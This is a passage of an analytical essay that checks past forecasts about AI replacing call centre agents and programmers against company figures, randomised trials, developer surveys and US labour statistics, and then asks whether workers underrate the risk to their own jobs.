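The forecasts that come due this month are more cautious. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Gartner (2022) predicted that AI would automate 10% of agent interactions by 2026, up from an estimated 1.6%. It also predicted that the technology would reduce agents' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. Gartner estimated that there were about 17 million agents worldwide.

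The two numbers are hard to reconcile. One in ten interactions is roughly the work of 1.7 million agents, so saving $80 billion would mean saving about $47,000 per agent. The average American representative earned $38,510 in 2020, and agents in India or the Philippines earn far less. Most of the saving would therefore have to come from calls that software handles only in part. Gartner thought that having software collect the customer's name, policy number and reason for calling could save up to a third of an agent's time on a call. If an average agent costs $20,000 a year, $80 billion is 24% of the total bill. To save that much, companies would have to fully automate a tenth of interactions and save about 16% on all the others.

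Gartner's one-in-ten forecast may prove too low, which would be unusual for Gartner. Several large companies now report that software handles half or more of their customers' questions. But companies with high figures are the most likely to publish them, and millions of agents work for companies that publish none.

In its newest forecasts, Gartner expects some customer service work to return to people, though it once expected them to almost disappear from the field. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved problem, more than many offshore agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, vendors to stop selling below cost and companies to give the software harder problems. It also predicts that new regulation will increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028.

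### The Tata Consultancy Services statement

In April 2024, K. Krithivasan, chief executive of the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), told the Financial Times that AI would leave "minimal" need for call centres in as soon as a year, according to the summary in the Australian Financial Review's reprint of the story, *AI could kill call centres, says boss of Tata IT business* (2024). TCS sells technology services to multinational companies, so he was speaking as a developer.

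His own words were more cautious. CX Today quotes him as saying that "in an ideal phase" there should be very few incoming calls. Software would look at a customer's transactions, predict the problem and fix it before the customer phoned. He said he didn't "think we are there today" but that it could happen "maybe a year or so down the line". He also said TCS had not yet seen any job reduction.

The forecast was wrong, even on a generous reading of "a year or so". More than two and a half years later, companies still employ millions of people to answer calls. His Brier score is 0.25 if we read "maybe" as a 50% chance, or 1 if we go by the headline alone and treat it as a certainty.

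The progress of chatbots is weak evidence that his forecast may still come true at a later date. The forecast depended on software that prevents calls, and most of what companies have bought since then answers them.

### Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats and that Klarna now needed a little over 2,000 agents instead of 3,000. The agents worked for outside suppliers, so Klarna could reduce their number without laying off its own staff. Siemiatkowski says the agents Klarna no longer needed moved to other work at those suppliers, but he is an interested party and wasn't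 their employer.

In May 2025 Klarna began hiring human agents again. Siemiatkowski later said that the company had focused too much on cost and that human contact would become a "VIP experience", according to CX Dive. Klarna recruited some of the new agents from among its customers, and these agents can work when they like, as Uber drivers do.

Klarna gave the chatbot more work after changing course, though many people took the change as proof that the chatbot had failed. By the third quarter of 2025, it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. Klarna misjudged how much customers would value a human, but its forecast of how much routine work the software could do was apparently right. All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to go public when it launched the chatbot.

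Klarna's total headcount is also often cited in this argument. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* reports that it fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to around 2,907 in 2025, while Siemiatkowski has spoken of a fall from 7,000 to 3,000. We can learn little about customer service from either figure, or from his forecast that headcount will drop below 2,000 by 2030, because most of the agents were never on Klarna's payroll.

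Salesforce employs customer service agents and also sells Agentforce, software that answers customers' questions. It began using Agentforce on its own help site in early 2025. Later that year its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the software and human agents had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical customer satisfaction. A former employee called Benioff's account a lie and said the software was "not ready for primetime".

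Salesforce has since published a less dramatic account, saying it moved hundreds of support engineers to other jobs and didn't refill some posts. The company gives no total, so outsiders can't confirm the 4,000. Agentforce had by then resolved 63% of the 2.6 million conversations it had handled, so more than a third of those customers needed further help. Benioff also had a reason to choose the largest number he could defend, because removing posts at Salesforce helps to sell Agentforce.

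The forecast that failed fastest came from a buyer of the technology rather than a vendor, Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of a new voice bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

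The agents disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", so the 45 roles were not redundant.

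The bank and the union may both have been right about the calls, since a bot can answer 2,000 a week while the total rises by more than that. But the bank's figure was a weak argument for the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine each per working day. Agents on an enquiry line normally take several times as many, so the bot was probably doing the work of 10 or 15 people.

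### Contacts handled and posts removed

Vendors usually report the share of contacts that software handles, and readers tend to assume that the same share of jobs will go. The companies' own figures don't support this:

| Company | Contacts handled by software | Change in human posts |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, 2024 | Two-thirds of chats | About 700 fewer agents needed out of 3,000 (−23%) |
| Salesforce, 2025 | About half of conversations | From 9,000 to about 5,000 (−44%), according to Benioff |
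| ServiceNow, 2025 | 75% of queries | Steady, according to observers whom Mitchell cites |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | About 2,000 calls a week | 45 cuts announced, then reversed |

The gap at Klarna arises partly because the chatbot handles the easy questions. Siemiatkowski said customers often just wanted to know whether they had paid. For that alone to explain the gap, the remaining third of chats would have to take, on average, more than six times as long as those the chatbot took over, which seems too long. Agents presumably also answered phone calls and emails that the chatbot didn't handle.

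A chatbot can also attract questions that customers would never have waited on the phone to ask. These questions increase the chatbot's share of contacts without saving agents any time. In a growing company, the number of difficult questions may rise fast enough to keep every agent busy, which could explain ServiceNow's steady headcount.

Salesforce is the exception, since its support posts fell almost as much as the share of conversations handled by humans. That could mean that its software handles harder questions than Klarna's, that it had more support staff than it needed, or that Benioff's numbers include people who moved to other jobs.

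### What an AI assistant does for agents

Software can also reduce the need for agents by making each one faster. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a large company that sells business software. An AI assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting.

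Agents who used the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. The gain was 34% for new and low-skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced and skilled, probably because the software was trained on past chats that included those of the best agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often, and agents with the assistant were less likely to quit.

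A company whose agents resolve 14% more issues per hour can handle the same number of issues in about 12% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.14). The study doesn't show whether companies use the gain to employ fewer people or to answer more questions. It suggests that newcomers have the most to gain from working with AI, but payroll data have since pointed to falling employment among young workers in jobs like these.

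### What managers and agents expect

Managers' plans are more modest than vendors' forecasts. In September and October 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders around the world. Thirty-one percent had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by the end of March 2027. Sixty-three percent were reducing headcount by not replacing people who left, and 85% were giving agents new responsibilities. The 31% figure combines layoffs that had already happened with plans that may change, so it can't be scored as a forecast even after March 2027.

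Layoffs are also a poor measure of job losses in this occupation. Handel's BLS study points out that relying on attrition slows an occupation's decline, but call centre agents quit so often that the decline can still be quick. If 30% leave each year, a company that stops hiring will lose about half its agents in two years without layoffs, so a manager could expect that loss and still truthfully deny planning any layoffs.

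Agents' own views appear mostly in disputes such as the one at Commonwealth Bank. Agents there were right about their current workload, which they could judge because they could see how many calls were waiting. But their claim was not a forecast, and it covered only one employer, with about 2,400 contact centre staff. The union's warning that the 45 job cuts were the "tip of the iceberg" is closer to a forecast, but it gives no number or date.

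Employers in the Philippines have made a forecast that can be checked. In 2022 the country's outsourcing trade body, IBPAP, set a goal of adding 1.1 million jobs to reach about 2.5 million by 2028. The industry had about 1.82 million jobs in 2024, so it would have to grow by roughly 8% a year to meet the goal. A trade body's goal is partly a request for government support, and the total includes many jobs outside call centres, but the goal does assume that AI will not replace Filipino workers.

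### Employment since 2018

The number of US customer service jobs grew by 32% between 2008 and 2018. In the year to May 2025, however, it fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, to about 2.6 million, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Total US employment grew by 0.8% over the same year.

Customer service employment has fallen faster than BLS projected. An earlier edition of BLS's *Customer Service Representatives* counted 2,982,900 jobs in 2022 and projected a loss of 162,700, or 5%, by 2032. The latest edition counts 2,666,000 in 2025, so the occupation lost almost 317,000 jobs in three years, nearly twice the loss BLS had projected for ten. BLS now projects another 5% decline by 2035. If employment instead keeps falling at the 2022–25 rate of about 3.7% a year, it will drop by 31% in a decade, a decline few occupations of this size have had.

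Pay has also lagged slightly behind inflation. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports that representatives earned an average of $46,590 in May 2025. That was 21% more than in 2020, while consumer prices rose by about 25%. These estimates combine six surveys over three years, so they respond slowly to change. The drop reported for 2025 probably began earlier, and the full effect of software that companies bought in 2025 won't appear in the figures for some time.

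Gartner's 85%, if read as a forecast of job losses, was therefore wrong about the direction until at least 2020. The number of representatives in the United States has fallen since 2022, but in 2025 it was still about a sixth higher than in 2011. Krithivasan's later forecast was right about the direction of American employment from the start, but a fall of about 5% in a year is far from "minimal" need.

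AI is only one possible cause of the fall. Customers were moving to websites and apps long before ChatGPT, and companies can send the work abroad. BLS lists 18 occupations it expects AI to affect. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing, these occupations lost 1.6% of their jobs, or roughly 150,000, in the year to May 2025. Customer service accounts for most of that net loss, so the list provides little independent evidence that AI is responsible.

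Offshoring probably explains part of the fall. IBPAP counted about 1.57 million outsourcing jobs in the Philippines in 2022, around 250,000 more than two years earlier, while American call centres were shrinking. If software had been replacing agents everywhere, the Philippines should have been among the first places to lose jobs, because its agents do so much routine work for foreign companies. But the Philippine total includes back-office jobs and work for clients in many countries, so we can't subtract it from the American losses to find the share due to AI.

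The Indian figures are even less helpful. The industry group Nasscom counts more than five million workers, but that total includes programmers and IT staff, and most of the debate about it concerns them. Tens of thousands of call centre jobs could disappear without visibly changing the total, so we can't use it to judge how Krithivasan's forecast held up in India.

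## Programmers: forecasts about code written by machines

Unlike call centre agents, who rarely build the chatbots that answer their customers, many programmers build the tools that automate their own work, and they are often the first to use them. If technical knowledge makes people better at forecasting automation, programmers' forecasts should be better than most, but their record is mixed. They have usually been right that they would keep their jobs, but they have misjudged how much the tools were helping them and how soon they would let the tools write most of their code.

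### Programming without programmers, 1954–1985

In the early 1950s a programmer had to turn every formula into a long list of machine instructions. Researchers called software that did this translation "automatic programming". In November 1954 the IBM team developing the programming language FORTRAN wrote that it "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". They were largely right if coding meant writing machine instructions. FORTRAN came out in 1957 and cut the number of statements in a typical program to about a twentieth. But people soon called writing FORTRAN "coding" too, and FORTRAN programs had many bugs.

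Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write some of the first AI programs, went further in 1960. In an essay about what companies would be like in 1985, he thought it far more likely that "the programming occupation will become extinct" than that programmers would become all-powerful. Strictly speaking, he only compared two outcomes, and neither happened. By the mid-1980s the United States had more than 400,000 programmers.

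In *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982), James Martin, a consultant who had worked at IBM, argued that companies were buying computers much faster than they could find programmers, so office staff would have to build their own applications with simpler tools. Much of this adoption forecast came true when millions of office workers learned to use spreadsheets. Programmers still kept their jobs, and the Census Bureau report *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen 2016) counted 450,000 American IT workers in 1970 and 4.6 million in 2014.

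Over about seventy years up to the 2020s, machines took over more and more of what people had called coding. The number of paid programmers still rose, because with each new tool, demand for software grew by more than enough to offset the labour saved. This history is a good reason to doubt that a large share of machine-written code will mean few programmers, but only if people still have something to do that the machine can't.

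### What technology executives predicted

The best-known recent forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells its Claude models to programmers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said on 10 March 2025 that he thought we would be in a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code".

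This is an adoption forecast, and he didn't say whose code he meant. He also didn't forecast that programmers would lose their jobs by those dates. He said they would still have to decide what to build, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive as long as such tasks remained. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually but gave no date. Fortune (2025) nevertheless introduced the forecast as one that could kill thousands of jobs, and a photo caption dropped his "may".

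The first deadline passed in September 2025. The next month Amodei said at a Salesforce conference that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so his forecast was roughly right for them, though perhaps a little early.

He was wrong by a wide margin for the industry as a whole. The best evidence comes from the annual user survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. In mid-2025 it asked which tasks users did mostly or partly with AI. Stack Overflow (2025) reported each option for a different group of respondents, but we can convert the results back into head counts. About 30,500 people answered for writing code. Roughly 6% of them did it mostly with AI, 41% did it partly with AI and 24% had no plans to use AI for it. If AI wrote all the code of the first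 group and half the code of the second, and everyone wrote the same amount, AI's share of the code would have been about 27%.

The evidence for 2026 varies widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) in open-source projects about AI. That figure is a minimum, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. At one company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI, the share reached about 90%. Amodei's forecast of "essentially all" was therefore premature for the industry in March 2026, but he said "may", which softens his score to 0.25 if we read it as a 50% chance.

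Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, disagreed with Amodei the same week. He thought AI could write 20–30% of code, and that companies would use the extra productivity to build more software. He gave no deadline, but his number was much closer to where the industry was in 2025. IBM also sells coding assistants, so an interest in selling them doesn't explain the disagreement. Krishna's customers are mostly large, old companies, while Anthropic was watching its own engineers.

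Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and others would probably have an AI that year that could be "a sort of midlevel engineer". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the best public model at the end of 2025 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around five hours, and 80% of those that take roughly half an hour. Most managers would expect a mid-level engineer to be more reliable than that, so the forecast was early. It was only slightly early, because by late 2026 models often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more.

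Here are the main forecasts, including some that still have years to run:

| Forecast | Kind | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, July 2023: no programmers in five years | Employment | 2028 | Very unlikely |
| Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, June 2024: "possible that most developers are not coding" | Adoption | About June 2026 | Too hedged to fail |
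| Zuckerberg, January 2025: an AI mid-level engineer | Capability | End of 2025 | Somewhat early |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | Adoption | September 2025 | Roughly true at Anthropic, by his account, and false for the industry |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | Adoption | March 2026 | False for the industry |
| Krishna, March 2025: AI writes 20–30% of code, not 90% | Adoption | None given | About right for 2025 |
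| Zuckerberg, April 2025: "maybe half" of Meta's development done by AI | Adoption | April 2026 | Depends on Meta's internal figures |
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, 2025: AI writes 95% of code | Adoption | 2030 | Open |

Only Mostaque's forecast is about the number of jobs, and it looks the least accurate. The forecasts about code were too early for ordinary companies, but only by months or a few years.

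Amodei also gave a probability, which hardly anyone else in these disputes has done. In the same March 2025 talk, he said with 70 or 80% confidence that models would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer within "another two years, three years, maybe four years". A 75% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.06 if this happens by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

He told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview that AI had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". He also complained that people had mistaken his forecast about 90% of code for a forecast about 90% of software engineers.

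### What programmers expected

Stack Overflow first asked "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" in 2024, so there is no figure for 2023. Slashdot's *Coders Don't Fear AI, Reports Stack Overflow's Massive 2024 Survey* quotes the company saying that it was asking the question "for the first time".

| Answer | All respondents, 2024 | Professionals, 2024 | People learning to code, 2024 | All respondents, 2025 |
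|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12.1% | 11.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Not sure | 19.6% | 18.7% | 27.1% | 21.3% |
| No | 68.3% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 63.6% |

The share of developers who saw a threat rose from 12% in 2024 to 15% in 2025. The 2024 figures are from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives the 64% as the figure for developers in general, down from 68% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) presents the same 2025 figures as the answers of people learning to code and concludes that concern "stayed flat" at 15.0%. It seems to have compared learners in 2024 with all respondents in 2025.

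Like most questions about worry, the survey's question about whether AI threatens developers' jobs gives no date, so a "no" isn't quite a forecast. Stack Overflow's *Developers want more, more, more* (2024) summarized the results as showing that developers "don't see AI as a threat to their jobs", which leaves out the fifth who weren't sure.

The main survey results for 2026 are about mood more than job security. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 33% of respondents were unhappy at work and 22% were happy. The share working in a one-person organisation rose from about 4% to about 10%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) suggests that AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision, may be helping people start businesses alone. It also notes how long job searches now take, which could have the same effect. *How tech workers are feeling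 in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) describes a workforce split in two, with one half feeling more capable because of AI and the other less sure they still have a place.

The surveys also contain adoption forecasts that we can score, because Stack Overflow asked people who weren't using AI tools whether they planned to start soon:

| Survey | Already using AI tools | Using or planning to | Using a year later |
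|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 70% | 62% |
| 2024 | 62% | 76% | 79% |

Programmers slightly overestimated their adoption the first time and slightly underestimated it the second, but their forecasts about agents were less accurate. In 2025, 31% were using agents, another 17% planned to, and 38% had no plans to. By April 2026, 59% of respondents to a smaller Stack Overflow survey used them. Unless the two samples were very different, some people who had ruled agents out or wanted only autocomplete changed their minds within a year.

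Between 2024 and 2025, the share of programmers with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% to 60%, even as more of them used the tools. A programmer's opinion of a tool is therefore a poor guide to whether they will use it next year. Employers and competitors also influence that decision.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents to the Stack Overflow survey choose to take part, mostly after seeing it on Stack Overflow's website, blog or mailing list. The number of responses fell from more than 65,000 in 2024 to about 31,000 in 2026, while many programmers began asking a chatbot instead of visiting the site, so the survey may be losing the heaviest users of AI. In 2026 Stack Overflow also changed the question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so small changes since 2025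 mean little.

### METR's randomised trial

Programmers' forecasts about their own productivity are easier to test, because the result arrives within hours. Between February and June 2025, METR tested the forecasts of 16 experienced programmers who contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had about 1.1 million lines of code.

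Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had defined the tasks before learning whether they could use AI, they wouldn't look more productive just because they used it to write longer code or split a job into pieces.

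METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, gave them the details of the study and paid them more for accurate answers. The table converts everyone's answers to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
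| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 40% longer, but even the low end is far from what anyone forecast. After weeks of working both with and without AI, the programmers still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged the tool's effect. Knowledge of the job seems to have helped a little, because their forecast of that effect missed by 43 points, while the machine-learning experts' missed by 57. The economists, who were third parties, did no better than the machine-learning experts.

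These programmers overrated the tools, which is the opposite of the error expected from someone who wanted to believe that programmers were irreplaceable. But they were asked about help with their work, not about replacement, and people like to think that a tool they have chosen is working.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible causes of the slowdown against screen recordings, interviews and other data, and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, the models lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and the output was so unreliable that programmers accepted less than 44% of it. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output.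 Some said using AI took less effort, which may be one reason it felt faster.

The result applies to a narrow group, and developers starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code might well have been faster with the same tools. The sample was also small. It included 16 people, who reported their own working times, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

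### Why the 2025 result doesn't describe the tools of 2026

METR began a second experiment later in 2025, but it failed. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), programmers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they wouldn't work without it. Those who benefited most were the least willing to risk being randomly assigned to go without it, and they could also leave the tasks where AI would help most out of the experiment.

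In the data that METR did collect, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more and from 15% less to 9% more, respectively (METR, 2026), so both results are consistent with no effect. Both probably understate the true gain. METR thought AI had probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

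The 18% saving is close to the 24% that the programmers forecast in the first trial. They may have been roughly right about the size of the effect but about a year too early, the same mistake Zuckerberg and Amodei made. Others have pointed out that programmers' reports of their own speed were unreliable in 2025, which is still a reason to distrust the very large gains some of them report now.

The tools had also changed. In early 2025 most people in the trial were prompting a model inside an editor and correcting its output. The agents of late 2025 could search a project, write code, run the tests and fix their own mistakes for hours. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has also led AI at Tesla, is about as well informed as a working programmer can be. In October 2025 he said on a podcast that agents didn't yet work well and that fixing their problems would take about a decade.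 In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself in November to having agents write about 80% of it in December. His ten-year forecast was about agents that could work like an employee, so it may still come true. But in October he hadn't foreseen how he would be doing his own job by December.

### More code than software

A company doesn't necessarily produce much more software when AI writes most of its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 programmers at a company that ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The programmers did double their pull requests per person, and the share that later had to be reversed didn't rise.

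Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the number per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company coped mainly by letting more pull requests skip human review, which may cause problems if the AI reviewers miss serious faults.

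If output per programmer doubled and total output tripled, about one and a half times as many people must have been submitting code. Some of them may not have been programmers by trade, and this was one company, probably a growing one, but it doesn't seem to have needed fewer people even with AI writing 90% of its code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at a larger part of the industry. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. We would expect the smaller rise in releases if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose it takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Each release then takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77 of the original time, so the same people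 can produce about 30% more releases. If coding took no time at all, they could still produce only 56% more (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

The true share surely varies between companies, and AI is now speeding up testing and review as well. But the calculation shows how AI could write 90% of a company's code, as Amodei forecast, while the company still needed most of its engineers. For his longer-term forecast to come true, AI would also have to take over the planning, the checking and the dealings with customers.

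### Programmers and developers in the official figures

Either side can easily find American statistics to support it, because BLS counts "computer programmers" separately from "software developers". BLS defines programmers as people who write and test code, mostly from someone else's specifications. Developers work out what users need and design the software, and usually write code too. Most people who call themselves programmers would count as developers.

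Employment in the two occupations has moved in opposite directions. BLS counted about 250,000 computer programmers in 2018, after a 41.3% fall over the previous decade, and about 121,000 in 2024. The number of software developers grew from about 1.37 million to about 1.69 million over the same six years. Combined employment rose by about 12%. BLS revised its occupational categories during this period, so the change for each occupation is approximate, but no plausible correction would reverse either one.

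Part of the shift is a change in job title. As tools took over routine coding, employers expected the same person to design the software too, and hired that person as a "developer" or "engineer". In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that more than a quarter of America's computer programming jobs had disappeared in two years, but that the number of software developers had barely changed. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that AI was eliminating the profession.

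BLS had good reasons to blame offshoring for the fall before 2018. A company can send a written specification to a programmer in Bangalore, pay much less than it would pay an American, and check the result when it comes back. A job that consists of finding out what the accounts department wants is much harder to send abroad. The timing also fits, because no AI tool could write useful programs in 2008–18. BLS classes offshoring as an effect of older computing, since companies couldn't have done it on this scale without cheap networks.

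A clear specification made this work easy to send abroad, and it also makes the work easy to give to an AI. As with telemarketing, someone who forecast in 2008 that machines would eliminate these jobs would have been right about the job losses but wrong about their cause, at least until about 2022.

### Young developers

The strongest evidence that AI has begun to eliminate programming jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow millions of workers through July 2025. By then the number of software developers aged 22–25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had kept growing.

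The economists found a similar pattern in other jobs that AI can do much of, including customer service. In the most exposed occupations, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell 13% relative to the least exposed. In an update that November, the figure was 16%. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them learn or check their work.

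Critics have offered other explanations. Technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. A change in American tax law also made software developers more expensive to employ from 2022 until Congress reversed it in 2025. Advertised software jobs began to fall in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared and long before AI could do a junior developer's work.

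Brynjolfsson and his colleagues dealt with some of this by comparing workers within the same company in the same month. If rising interest rates make a company cut all its staff equally, the comparison doesn't attribute the cuts to AI. They also found the pattern when they left out technology companies, and when they left out computer jobs. This makes it more likely that AI is affecting young workers in general. It is much weaker evidence about developers, because results that exclude them can't show why their numbers fell. For example, a company that had hired too many junior coders in 2021 would look the same in this data as one that had replaced them with AI.

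The Budget Lab at Yale, however, found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole by late 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Danish records through 2024, even in exposed occupations. Neither result contradicts the payroll study, because a fall in hiring among 22- to 25-year-olds in a few occupations is too small to move a national average.

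Employers mostly report that AI has increased hiring. Linux Foundation (2026) puts its net effect on technical hiring at +26% in 2025 and +31% in 2026. The effect was negative only at the largest organisations, at −4%. If these figures are the share of employers reporting more hiring minus the share reporting less, a company with ten staff counts as much as one with ten thousand, so the largest employers could be cutting more jobs than all the others add. The Linux Foundation also sells training and certificates to people who want these jobs.

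If AI caused even part of the fall in employment among young developers, the professionals who told Stack Overflow in 2024 that it didn't threaten their current job have mostly been right so far. But the question couldn't measure the main effect, because people who haven't been hired have no current job to lose. People learning to code, who were about to look for work, were more worried than the professionals and less sure of their answer.

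## Whether people underrate the risk to their own job

The professional programmers who saw no threat from AI may have judged their position correctly, or they may have shown own-job optimism, the tendency to rate one's own job as safer than other people's. Several well-known surveys appear to find this tendency in the whole workforce, but most can't distinguish optimism from accuracy. Researchers who compared workers' stated chances of losing their jobs with actual job losses found that the workers had overrated the risk. The best evidence for own-job optimism comes from AI researchers, who in 2016 expected machines to be able to take over trucking within about a decade and AI research in about a century.

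### Surveys that seem to find it

In June and July 2015 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, telephoned 2,001 adults, 1,100 of whom had jobs. *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016) reports that 65% of the adults expected robots and computers to "do much of the work currently done by humans" within 50 years. But 80% of the workers thought their own job or occupation would definitely or probably still exist "in its current form" at that point.

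Edwards and Edwards (2017) found a wider gap among readers of the news site Quartz. In July 2017, 90% of 1,600 readers said that up to half of all jobs would disappear through automation within five years, while 91% saw no risk to their own jobs. Nearly half expected to have an AI employee by then, but only 6% expected an AI boss. The readers chose to take part, so they don't represent workers in general.

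One of the Quartz figures also looks wrong. Edwards and Edwards write that 55% of people earning less than $75,000 were certain they would lose their jobs. If only 9% of all respondents saw any risk, people earning less than $75,000 could have made up at most 16% of the sample (9 ÷ 55). That is possible, but the statistic may have been reversed, meaning that 55% of the people who were certain earned less than $75,000.

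Udemy's *Inside the AI Blind Spot* (2025) reports a YouGov survey from September 2025. Of the 1,291 respondents in the United Kingdom, 70% worried about AI's effect on jobs across the economy and 39% worried about their own job security. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* gives the American figures as 72% and 47%. Udemy sells training courses, so it has a reason to describe workers as complacent.

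Udemy compares these workers to newspaper journalists in the 2000s, who supposedly saw that the internet would transform their industry but thought their own jobs were safe. This would be a good example of own-job optimism if anyone had recorded the journalists' forecasts, but Udemy cites only the fall in newsroom employment, which it puts at over 50% between 2008 and 2020. That figure is right for newspapers, but newsrooms overall lost only about a quarter of their jobs.

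The share of people who worry about their own job also depends on the question. A month before Udemy's survey, a poll of 2,600 British adults for the Trades Union Congress found that over half were concerned about what AI and other new technologies would do to their jobs, a concern that could include a change of duties (Jackson, 2025, *Over Half of UK Adults Worried About AI's Impact on Their Job*). Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that one in three adults think AI could put their job at risk.

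### Why both answers can be right

If a fifth of all jobs disappear, four in five workers will keep theirs. A survey in which everyone expects large job losses and 80% expect to keep their own job could therefore be accurate.

Most people can be right that their risk is below average. Suppose that of ten workers, two have a 90% chance of losing their jobs and eight have a 5% chance. The average risk is 22%, and eight of the ten are well below it.

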